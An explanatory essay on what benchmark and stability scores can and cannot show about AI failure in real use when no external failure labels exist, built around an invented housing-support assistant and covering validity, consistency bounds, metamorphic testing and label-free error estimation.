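# What benchmark scores can show about real-world AI failure when no external failure labels exist

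## What is a benchmark-only score, and what would make it evidence of real-world failure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring an artificial intelligence (AI) model's responses. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and buyers use them to choose between products. Regulators rely on them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

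A benchmark-only score is one that an evaluator computes entirely from a model's outputs on a test set, with no record of failures in actual use. Many research papers introduce their own benchmark, report that current models score badly on it, and suggest that those models will fail in use. Some of these papers report a stability score, which measures how often a model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question or rewords it without changing its meaning. Others report a robustness score, which measures how well a model keeps its performance when someone deliberately alters the inputs. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real-world outcomes that readers take them to represent.

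### How outputs become a number

An evaluator sends each test item to the model under fixed settings and saves the output. A scoring rule then gives each output a mark, and the average of the marks is the score. The rule may simply look for the word "yes", or it may pass the output to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's work. Much of the appeal of this process is that it can run without a human reader. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but recommends them as particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short. Technical guides do not always explain what the score means. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, excludes the interpretation of results from its best-practice document.

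An invented example will serve throughout. A government office plans to put an assistant on its website to answer questions about housing support. A research team writes 1,000 yes/no questions, each in two wordings with the same meaning, such as "Can a full-time student apply?" and "Is a full-time student allowed to apply?" The assistant answers all 2,000. In 920 pairs the two answers match, and in 80 pairs one answer is yes and the other no. The team reports:

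stability score = 1 − 80/1,000 = 0.92

It then states that the assistant would harm people who depend on the service, but the 0.92 measures only how often two answers agreed on these questions in this run.

### Answer keys and external failure labels

The team computed 0.92 by comparing outputs only with each other, so it needed no correct answers. If it had also written an answer key, the benchmark's own list of correct answers, it could have marked each output right or wrong and reported accuracy too. Accuracy would still be a benchmark-only score, because the key covers the questions the team thought of and contains no record of what applicants later asked, what the assistant told them, or whether anyone noticed a mistake.

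An external failure label is a judgement that a particular output or event in use was a failure, made by people independent of the benchmark or based on records independent of it. A caseworker produces one by reading a saved conversation and finding that the assistant wrongly turned away an eligible student. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement with AI, lists human-coded labels, scientific instruments and administrative data among the possible sources of validation evidence. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite the Epic sepsis model, a widely used hospital warning system, which missed 67% of sepsis cases despite having done well in internal validation. Calculating that figure required hospital records, separate from the model's warnings, of which patients had sepsis.

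Labels can be wrong as well. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a test for "compulsive rigidity" that researchers might check against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that in such a case the criterion, which is the outcome a score should predict, may be no more valid than the test. Here, the criterion is failure in deployment. Even so, the caseworker's label is independent of the benchmark and based on actual use, and a second caseworker can check it.

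### The steps from a score to harm

The team's claim about harm depends on four inferences. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane recommends writing out every inference in such an argument, along with its assumptions, before judging whether the conclusion is plausible.

| Step | Claim in the example | Evidence the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score to behaviour on test items | Rewording changed the assistant's answer to 80 of the 1,000 questions | Saved outputs, a correct scoring rule, repeated runs, and a check that both wordings mean the same |
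| Behaviour on test items to behaviour in use | The assistant also changes its answers when applicants reword their questions | A sample of real queries, or grounds for treating the test questions as one; the same model version and settings |
| Behaviour in use to failure | Some of these answers break the requirements of the service | Written requirements, and external failure labels for particular outputs |
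| Failure to harm | Applicants lose money or housing as a result | Records of what applicants did next, and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise |

Language models often choose their words with some randomness, so the assistant may answer yes and later no to the same wording. Unless the team runs each wording several times, it cannot separate the effect of rewording from this random variation. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) gives an example. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on a set of questions about small tables of data and on another about logical fallacies. On individual table questions, their results were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next. Their results were less consistent on the fallacy questions, a difference the averages do not show.

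NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the items are only a selection from that population, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on questions of that kind. Even these similar questions may be quite different from real ones, since applicants write half a sentence, paste in a letter, or ask about a cousin's tenancy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that understanding risk in practice requires examining real deployments, including how different users interact with a system and what happens as a result.

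A failure is an output or action that breaks the requirements of its use, so identifying one requires knowing those requirements. Suppose the right answer to a question depends on the applicant's income, and the office requires the assistant to ask about income first. Answering just "yes" or "no" breaks that rule, whether or not the assistant gives the same answer to two wordings of the question. If the office requires only a link to the official form, either answer may be acceptable as long as it includes the link.

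Harm is the damage that may follow a failure. One eligible student who is wrongly told "no" never applies and loses months of support, while another who gets the same answer phones the office and loses ten minutes. Both outputs would receive the same failure label, so we would need information about the students to tell the cases apart.

Cronbach and Meehl made the general point that when a prediction fails, any link in the chain may be at fault. If the office launches the assistant and receives hardly any complaints, the test questions may have been unlike real ones, the disagreements may have concerned trivial matters, or people who receive wrong answers may seldom complain.

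### Reliability and validity

Psychologists worked through much of this with tests of intelligence and personality, and AI evaluators have borrowed their vocabulary.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. It is easy to confuse with the assistant's own consistency. If the team reran its whole test five times and got scores between 0.91 and 0.93, the measurement would be reliable even if the assistant kept contradicting itself. A reliable measurement can also be systematically wrong. The American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* gives the example of an incorrect answer key, which reduces validity without affecting reliability. Many benchmark papers give readers little information about even the precision of their scores. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that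 only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a criterion measured later. Cronbach and Meehl described measuring it by giving a test, later obtaining an independent measure of the criterion on the same subjects, and computing a correlation. (If both measurements happen at about the same time, they called it concurrent validity.) The test itself may be of no interest; in their example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test score predicts something useful. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines predictive validity as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. The housing team could not compute such a correlation even with perfect labels, because it has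 one assistant and one score. It would need scores and later failure counts for several assistants, or for several topics within the one assistant.

Content validity concerns the choice of test items. Cronbach and Meehl required the tester to define the universe of interest and sample from it systematically. Here that universe would be the questions applicants send, and 1,000 questions written by researchers are not a sample of it. Good sampling would give stronger grounds for inferring performance in use from test results, but it would not show which answers were failures.

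Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or trustworthiness. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. But anyone who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety needs further studies to rule out rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. A score labeled "instability" also has rival explanations. Some of the 80 pairs may differ slightly in meaning, or the scoring rule may have scored incorrectly a long answer in which an initial "yes" was later retracted.

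On this account, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the score itself. "One does not validate a test," Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." The *Standards* take the same position, and Salaudeen and colleagues apply it to AI. In their example, a model's success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the claim needs. They note that not everyone accepts this view of validity, citing Borsboom and colleagues. The dispute makes little difference here, since on either view anyone who infers harm from a score of 0.92 must justify that inference.

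A more serious objection is that science often manages without an agreed criterion. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first trusted it because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, then found that it gave more regular results than that sense, and eventually stopped treating the sense as the standard. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) recommends one kind of validity check where a validated reference exists and another, construct validity, where none does. Using construct validity, the team might build a good case, without any failure labels, that its test measures instability. But a wrongly rejected student is an event in the world. To say how often such events happen, or that low scores go with more of them, somebody has to observe some or defend an assumption in place of the observation.

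### Why the labels are often missing

Labelling is slow, especially when failures are rare. If a caseworker needs five minutes to read a conversation and check it against the rules, 2,000 conversations take about 167 hours. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious failure, a caseworker who reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has about a 90% chance of finding none. The office would have to read 100,000 conversations to expect ten failures, which would take more than 8,000 hours at the same pace.

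Privacy can prevent outside researchers from seeing any of the conversation logs. People who ask about housing support disclose their income, illnesses and family troubles, and the office may have no right to share those conversations. Often only the system's developer or operator holds the logs, and the researchers who built the benchmark work elsewhere.

Sometimes the parties have not agreed on what counts as a failure, which is a separate problem from ordinary disagreement between human labellers. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem with "aggressiveness". If one researcher takes it to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it does not. A current example is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence that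 AI agents might escape human control. The review does not assess criterion validity, on the grounds that no established gold-standard measures exist for the properties in question.

In the housing example, the office has not launched the assistant, so there are no failures in use to label. Labels from an earlier assistant might help if the new one behaves similarly, but the office would need evidence that it does. If the office waits for labels, the first ones may come from people the assistant has already misinformed. Cronbach and Meehl advised using a test in this position at most as a source of suggestions for other evidence to confirm. The office could follow this advice by having a caseworker read the 80 disagreeing pairs before launch.

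## What does a stability score prove without any labels?

If the two wordings mean the same and the question has only one correct answer, we know without labels that at least one answer is wrong in each of the housing assistant's 80 disagreeing pairs. A stability score can establish little else by itself, and even this applies to only some of the quantities that researchers call stability.

### Several quantities with one name

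Other researchers measure agreement across reruns of the same wording, rather than across rewordings as the housing team did. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, asked each of twelve model configurations 470 questions about venture-financing documents, 20 times each, and counted a question as unstable for a configuration unless all 20 answers matched.

Agreement across models is a property of the group, so two models can agree on most questions even if each would change its answer on a second run. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) studies what follows when two graders mark the same items differently.

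A fourth quantity, the stability score, describes the benchmark itself. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 random samples of questions from shortened benchmarks, ranked a set of models on each sample, and averaged the correlation between the rankings. The score equals 1 if the models come out in the same order every time, and it averaged 0.69 across mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. A benchmark could score 1 even if every model contradicted itself on a third of the questions.

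### Stability scores that use an answer key

Some stability measures are not label-free at all. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, take questions from existing benchmarks and place them in longer conversations. One module simulates a user with a particular first language, level of education, insurance status and manner of speaking. Another adds "baits", such as a wrong answer that the user claims to believe, or simply "Are you sure?" They then compare the model's results with and without the additions, using two rates:

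degradation rate = questions right before and wrong after ÷ questions right before

flip rate = questions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right ÷ all questions

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The added conversation turns 80 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right. The degradation rate is 10% and the flip rate 14%, while accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%. The rates therefore reveal changes that an average hides, but somebody must first mark every answer right or wrong. A model that moves from one wrong answer to another has not flipped, although its answers disagree. (On yes/no questions a change of answer is always a change of correctness, so there the flip rate needs no key. The degradation rate still does.)

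Kondrup and colleagues tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families on two mathematics benchmarks, a health benchmark and a safety benchmark. They report degradation rates above 15% for all four kinds of bait in every family. On the health questions, irrelevant context produced the highest rate, 27.2%. Simulated users produced rates of up to 12.5% on the safety benchmark and above 17% on the health benchmark. Flip rates were higher than degradation rates. The answer key for mathematics is a list of numbers. For health and safety, a judge model grades each response, and a change of more than 0.3 in the grade counts as a flip. Degradation and flip rates are both still benchmark-only scores.

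### The guarantee that needs no key

Take two inputs that share one correct answer. If the outputs differ, they cannot both match it, so at least one is wrong. A model that disagrees with itself on D of N pairs has therefore made at least D errors in 2N outputs:

error rate ≥ D ÷ 2N, which is half the disagreement rate

For the housing assistant this gives 80 ÷ 2,000, or 4%.

An exact version of the formula makes clear what the bound leaves out:

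error rate = d/2 + s + u/2

Here d is the disagreement rate, s is the share of pairs in which both outputs give the same wrong answer, and u is the share in which they give two different wrong answers. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024), a paper on combining the votes of several models, similarly splits disagreement in one of its proofs. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so u is zero and the assistant's error rate is 4% plus s. The team knows only that s is between 0% and 92%.

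At the low end, the assistant answered all 920 matching pairs correctly, and its only errors are the 80 in the disagreeing pairs. At the high end, it answered all 920 wrongly, which adds 1,840 errors for a total of 1,920 out of 2,000, or 96%. Few assistants would be that bad, but one could plausibly get both answers wrong in many pairs. For example, an assistant that answered "no" to everything would have a stability score of 1.00, and its error rate would be the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes".

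The range from 4% to 96% is 92 points wide, which equals the stability score. The two are always equal for yes/no questions, because the range runs from d/2 to 1 − d/2. A higher stability score therefore leaves the error rate less certain. With a score of 1.00, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, while with a score of 0 it would have to be exactly 50%. If the questions have more than two possible answers, the upper end of the range rises to 100% whatever the score, because both outputs in a disagreeing pair may be wrong.

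The 4% is also an average over the two wordings. All 80 errors could be in the second wordings, so the assistant may have answered every original question correctly. Narrowing any of these ranges requires further assumptions, for instance about how often two outputs share a mistake.

The argument extends to any number of reruns. If a question has one correct answer, the runs that gave it cannot outnumber the runs that gave the most common answer. So when a share m of the runs gave the most common answer, at least 1 − m of them were wrong. Averaged over all questions:

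error rate ≥ 1 − average share of the most common answer

With two runs, the share is 1 when they agree and 1/2 when they differ, so the bound is again half the disagreement rate. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) analyses the same quantity, which it calls self-consistency error. For a yes/no question that a model answers "yes" with probability p, this error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Extra runs tighten the bound a little. If the assistant says "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two runs will differ 18% of the time, so the average bound is 9%. With many runs, the bound approaches 10%.

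Alam gives an example in which 19 of 20 runs return $1,250,000, some in a different format, and one returns $1,500,000. Both figures can't be right, so at least 5% of the runs are wrong, and 95% are wrong if the correct answer is $1,500,000. Across the 427 questions that Alam kept after checking the benchmark for defects, an average of 1.9% of runs differed from the most common answer, so at least about 1.9% of those outputs were wrong. Alam's headline measure of instability is higher, at 8.7%, because it is the share of questions with at least one deviation in 20 runs. That share can rise but not fall as an evaluator adds runs, so it is not a minimum error rate.

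Two different models can take the place of two runs. Corrada-Emmanuel shows that the reasoning sometimes works even without matching individual answers. In one example, GPT-4 and a panel of human graders each marked 25 pairs of chatbot responses as a win for the first, a win for the second, or a tie. GPT-4 used the three marks 4, 18 and 3 times, and the panel used them 5, 10 and 10 times. Whatever the correct answers are, at least one grader was no more than 46% accurate on at least one of the three marks, though the counts don't show which grader.

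### The oracle problem in software testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They call any mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct a "test oracle". *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the "oracle problem" as the case in which the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or impractical to obtain. One response is metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. The tester checks a relation between several outputs instead of checking each one for correctness. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of a long number but does know that the number and its negative must have the same square.

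A metamorphic test transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and reports a violation if the outputs break the expected relation between them. In the housing team's test, the transformation is rewording and the relation is "same answer". Relations can also require the answer to change, for example when the tester adds a "not" to the question. Much of the method's appeal is that one relation can serve for any number of inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, including GPT-4. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation.

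A relation may link more than two outputs. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested models that judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. If sentence A implies B, and B contradicts C, then A must contradict C. A model that scored about 90% on a standard labelled test broke this rule in about 46% of the unlabelled triples where it applied. Each broken triple contains at least one wrong judgement out of three, so at least 15% of the model's judgements on those unlabelled triples were wrong, compared with about 10% on the labelled test.

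*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the method to tasks where people cannot supply the correct answer. One test case was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should not change. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared the engine's ratings across rotations and reflections. The ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The housing team's argument also applies to this numerical scale. If two ratings of the same position differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more, even though no one knows the correct rating.

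They also used a search algorithm to look for positions where the engine would contradict itself, and found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did. Each discrepancy is a real error, but a rate computed from them depends on how hard the algorithm searched. A stability score would similarly depend on how the questions were selected if a benchmark kept the ones that confused models most.

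In a separate test on forecasting questions, Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions four times to see how much inconsistency came from randomness alone. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large discrepancies they had found between paraphrases. The minimum error rate, however, holds regardless of why the outputs differed.

### When the conditions fail

A rewording might accidentally shorten "Is a full-time student allowed to apply?" to "Is a student allowed to apply?" If that changes the correct answer, even a perfect assistant would answer the two versions differently, so faulty rewordings tend to appear among the disagreements. If 50 of the 1,000 rewordings changed the correct answer, a perfect assistant would disagree with itself on exactly those 50 pairs without making any errors. A team that knows only how many rewordings may be faulty must therefore subtract that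 number from its 80 disagreements.

| Pairs whose two wordings may have different correct answers | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 96% |
| Up to 20 | 3% | 97% |
| Up to 50 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 80 or more | 0% | 100% |

If 8% of the rewordings are faulty, a stability score of 0.92 does not prove that the model made any errors. Error rates this high are common in rewordings. When Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults in the model. Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Kondrup and colleagues had a judge model check whether their additions preserved the original task. It approved at least 99% of the variants on the health benchmark and one mathematics benchmark, and 93% on the other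 mathematics benchmark. It approved only 35% on the safety benchmark, which they attribute partly to the judge refusing to engage with harmful prompts. They say that their safety results need confirmation on other benchmarks.

Rerunning the test does not expose a faulty rewording, because a question whose meaning has changed will keep getting a different answer. Cho and colleagues repeated their failed tests until each had ten runs. Violations caused by a faulty transformation recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for real faults. Reading the question pairs works better, and the housing team has to read only the 80 that disagree, since the others do not count toward the minimum error rate. If about 62% of the 80 survived this check, as in Cho and colleagues' sample, about 50 pairs would remain and the minimum error rate would be 2.5%.

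The other condition is that exactly one answer is correct. Cho and colleagues asked models how Charles II was related to Charles I, and both "son" and "successor" are correct. When both answers are acceptable, the disagreement contains no error, and the pair must be left out of the count, as it would be for a faulty rewording. With free-text answers, a program must also decide whether two differently worded outputs mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues' program often failed to recognise that two replies both meant "unknown".

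Sometimes the fault lies in the material that comes with the question. Alam removed seven questions because the task as written allowed two readings. For another 17, the excerpt given to the models lacked the evidence for the answer. Models changed their answers to these questions 33.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the questions that passed the checks. Alam then gave the models better excerpts for ten of them, but instability did not clearly fall, so the missing evidence may not have been the cause. Even so, if a model gives two different figures for something its excerpt does not contain, that is little evidence of how well it reads documents.

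A question may also have no acceptable yes/no answer. If the housing office requires the assistant to ask about income first, "yes" and "no" are both wrong. The bound still holds, but it is too low, because each pair contains two errors and the bound counts only one if the answers disagree and none if they match.

### Why agreement proves nothing

A stability score can prove that a model made errors on the test items if its answers change, but it cannot prove that the model made none, because a model can repeat a wrong answer. Corrada-Emmanuel writes that any method based on logical consistency alone "can never detect that classifiers agreeing in their answers are incorrect". Fluri and colleagues similarly warn that, with their own checks, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

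Repeated errors are common enough to matter. In Alam's data, models gave the same answer on all 20 runs for 91.3% of the combinations of question and model, but the correct answer on all 20 for only 86.0%, so in 5.3% a model gave the same wrong answer every time. Cho and colleagues used datasets with answer keys, so they could count the errors their relations missed. The source answer was wrong but the outputs still satisfied the relation in about 27% of tests, while the source answer was wrong and the outputs violated the relation in only about 10%. The relations therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong source answers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model that misjudges the source input often misjudges the follow-up in the same way. Measuring how closely consistency tracks correctness in general requires answer keys.

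Developers can also train a model to be consistent without teaching it more correct answers. Li and colleagues added a penalty for breaking logical rules, which they could apply to unlabelled sentences. Models trained this way with 1% of the labels became much more consistent than ordinary models trained with all of them. If the housing assistant's developer did something similar, the assistant could settle on the wrong answer in all 80 disagreeing pairs, which would raise its stability score from 0.92 to 1.00. If the other 920 pairs were right throughout, its error rate would double from 4% to 8%.

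## Can a failure rate be worked out from unlabelled outputs?

The housing assistant's 80 disagreements only narrow its error rate on the test to between 4% and 96%. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate a single rate from unlabelled outputs, and some of them often come within a few percentage points of the true rate. All of them add an assumption about how errors arise, and a theorem shows why such an assumption is necessary.

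### Two worlds with identical data

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who has a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), labelled examples from the past, and unlabelled examples from the setting where the classifier is now used. A quantity is identifiable if only one value is consistent with the available data and stated assumptions. Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, the classifier's accuracy in the new setting is identifiable if and only if the developer's data determine how correct labels depend on inputs there.

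For example, suppose the housing office launches the assistant and saves 10,000 queries with their answers. Full-time students sent 3,000 of the queries, and the assistant answered "no" every time. The other 7,000 answers are correct. If the rules exclude full-time students, the 3,000 answers are correct too, but if the council began admitting full-time students the week before launch, they are all wrong. The queries and answers are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only queries and answers gives the same failure rate for both. The true rates are 0% and 30%, so the formula is off by at least 15 percentage points in one of them. Labelled queries from before the rule change don't help, because they are also the same in both cases.

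Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier. If a second assistant differed from the first only in answering "yes" to students, a method that could compute the accuracy of both would also show which answer students should get.

Old labels help a developer who knows what has changed since they were collected. Suppose the team labelled 1,000 queries during a trial. Of the 500 from eligible people, 450 mentioned a child, as did 150 of the 500 from ineligible people. A crude assistant that answers "yes" whenever a query mentions a child would get 200 of the 1,000 wrong, or 20%. After launch, the share of queries that mention a child rises from 60% to 84%.

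Perhaps people with children now write more often, but someone who mentions a child is as likely to be eligible as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The assistant is still wrong on 25% of the queries that mention a child and 12.5% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 23%. Or perhaps eligible people now send 90% of the queries, and each group mentions children as often as before. This is label shift, and it gives an error rate of 12%. The rise to 84% fits both explanations. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a method that is right under one kind of shift is wrong under the other.

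The theorem rules out a method that works in every setting, but not one that works in many, and Garg and colleagues also propose a method of the second kind. It uses the confidence that a classifier attaches to each prediction. On labelled data, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the known error rate. In the new setting, they use the share below the same threshold as the estimated error rate. This assumes that the threshold separates errors from correct predictions equally well in both settings.

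### Disagreement as an estimate of error

The inconsistency argument gives a minimum error rate of half the disagreement rate, but in one case disagreement seems to give the error rate itself. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and compared their labels for the same unlabelled images. The share of images on which a pair disagreed was close to each classifier's error rate.

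In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Classifiers trained on different images, from different random starting points, had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of the test images. When only the order of the training images differed, the error rate was 33.5% and the disagreement rate was 30.2%.

Their explanation is a theorem about calibration. Many training runs of the same design form an ensemble, whose confidence in a label is the share of runs that choose it. The ensemble is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images that 70% of the runs label "cat" really are cats, and the same holds for every other label and percentage. The theorem is that if the ensemble is calibrated on the test data, the expected disagreement between two runs equals the expected test error.

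With two categories, the proof can start from the images that 90% of runs label "cat" and 10% label "dog". Two runs chosen at random disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Because the ensemble is calibrated, 90% of these images are cats, which a run gets wrong 10% of the time, and 10% are dogs, which a run gets wrong 90% of the time. The error rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, also 18%. If a fraction q of runs say "cat" instead, both rates are 2q(1 − q), so they match in every group of images and therefore overall. If calibration is imperfect, the two rates differ by at most the calibration error.

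Jiang and colleagues note that the result also covers repeated samples from a single calibrated model. The housing team might therefore want to report an error rate of 8%, equal to its disagreement rate, instead of a minimum of 4%. That would assume the assistant gave the same wrong answer to both wordings in exactly 40 of the 920 matching pairs. Calibration is also a strong condition for a language model. It implies that any answer the model gives every time is correct, but Alam's models sometimes gave the same wrong answer on every run.

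Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because a developer has to measure calibration on the new data, which requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace. Otherwise, the developer has to assume that calibration carries over from old data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using both CIFAR-10 test images and a second collection that adds pictures from another source. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on the CIFAR-10 images, and was worse overall on the second collection. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high or the data is unfamiliar, which is when a developer most needs it. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about circularity to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of this critique.

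Kirsch and Gal also point out that the disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct. Disagreement can still be useful, because in their results error rose almost in a straight line with it, and the actual gap between the two levelled off as disagreement grew. The calibration bound doesn't explain this pattern, so nobody can say in advance where it will hold. When Jiang and colleagues tried photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test style if the networks had prior training on a large image collection. The match failed when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

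Garg and colleagues compared the disagreement method with their own on many datasets for which they had the true labels. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test data | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, with natural changes in the images | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten and printed digits from other collections | 24.4 | 3.5 |
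| Animals of the same kinds as in training | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals of new kinds within the same categories | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects of new kinds within the same categories | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The confidence threshold does better in every row, but its error also grows when the test data contain kinds of animal or object absent from training. Without labels, a developer would not know which row resembles the new setting.

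Disagreement may work better for ranking, which is easier than estimating a failure rate. Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, compared four language models' labels for ten text datasets with those of a small helper model. For each language model, the ratio of agreements to disagreements correlated with accuracy across datasets, at 0.72 to 0.93. The model with the highest ratio was the most accurate on six of the ten datasets, but on one of the others it was 7.8 points less accurate than the best model. The ratio doesn't translate into an error rate, and the helper model needed labels for a sample equal to 5% of the data.

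### Three judges and no answer key

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with diseases that no test detects with certainty. They use latent-class models, which treat each patient's true condition as unobserved. The models use the pattern of results across several tests to estimate how common the disease is and how often each test errs. Dawid and Skene developed the same idea for human raters in 1979. These models usually assume conditional independence, which means that among patients with the same true condition, an error by one test doesn't change the chance of an error by another.

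Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended the approach to a wide class of machine-learning models. They proved that a developer can estimate a model's error from unlabelled data if the input splits into three parts that are independent given the correct label, and the model's score is the sum of a contribution from each part. This holds even if the unlabelled data are very different from the training data. The proof works by finding error rates that reproduce the observed relationships between the parts.

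A simple case needs only school algebra. Suppose three judge models mark each of the assistant's saved answers as "acceptable" or "failure". Assume that each judge is equally likely to err on either kind of answer, and that the judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Write c₁₂ for 2 × agreement − 1. Rearranging the equation gives:

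c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The other two pairs of judges give matching equations for c₁₃ and c₂₃. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other judges' accuracies:

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 82% of answers, and judge 3 agrees with each of them on 74%. Then c₁₂ is 0.64, and c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both 0.48. For judge 1 the formula gives 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so judge 1's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 90% for judge 2 and 80% for judge 3. If judge 1 marks 18% of answers as failures, its 90% accuracy implies a true failure rate of (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 10%.

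Two judges would not be enough. An agreement of 82% fits two judges who are each 90% accurate, but it also fits one perfect judge and one who is 82% accurate. Even with three judges, the square root could be −0.8, giving accuracies of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. Ruling that out requires assuming that the judges are right more often than wrong. Steinhardt and Liang illustrate this with a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones. If the meanings of "0" and "1" were swapped after training, every prediction would be wrong, but the unlabelled images would look the same.

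Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose the three judges behave as above on 90% of the answers but all make the same mistake on the other 10%, perhaps because none of them knows about a recent rule change. The agreement rates rise to 83.8%, 76.6% and 76.6%. The formula now estimates judge 1's accuracy at 0.91, but its true accuracy is 0.81. The estimates for all three judges are slightly higher than before, even though their true accuracies have fallen.

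Now suppose that all the judges are right about that 10%, because those answers are easy to check. Their verdicts and agreement rates are the same as before, but judge 1's accuracy really is 0.91. As in the two-worlds argument, the same verdicts can occur with different failure rates. Say the judges marked all of these answers as acceptable, and 10% of the other answers are failures. The overall failure rate is then 9% if the judges are right about these answers and 19% if they are wrong, but the formula gives about 9% in both cases.

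### How often language models share mistakes

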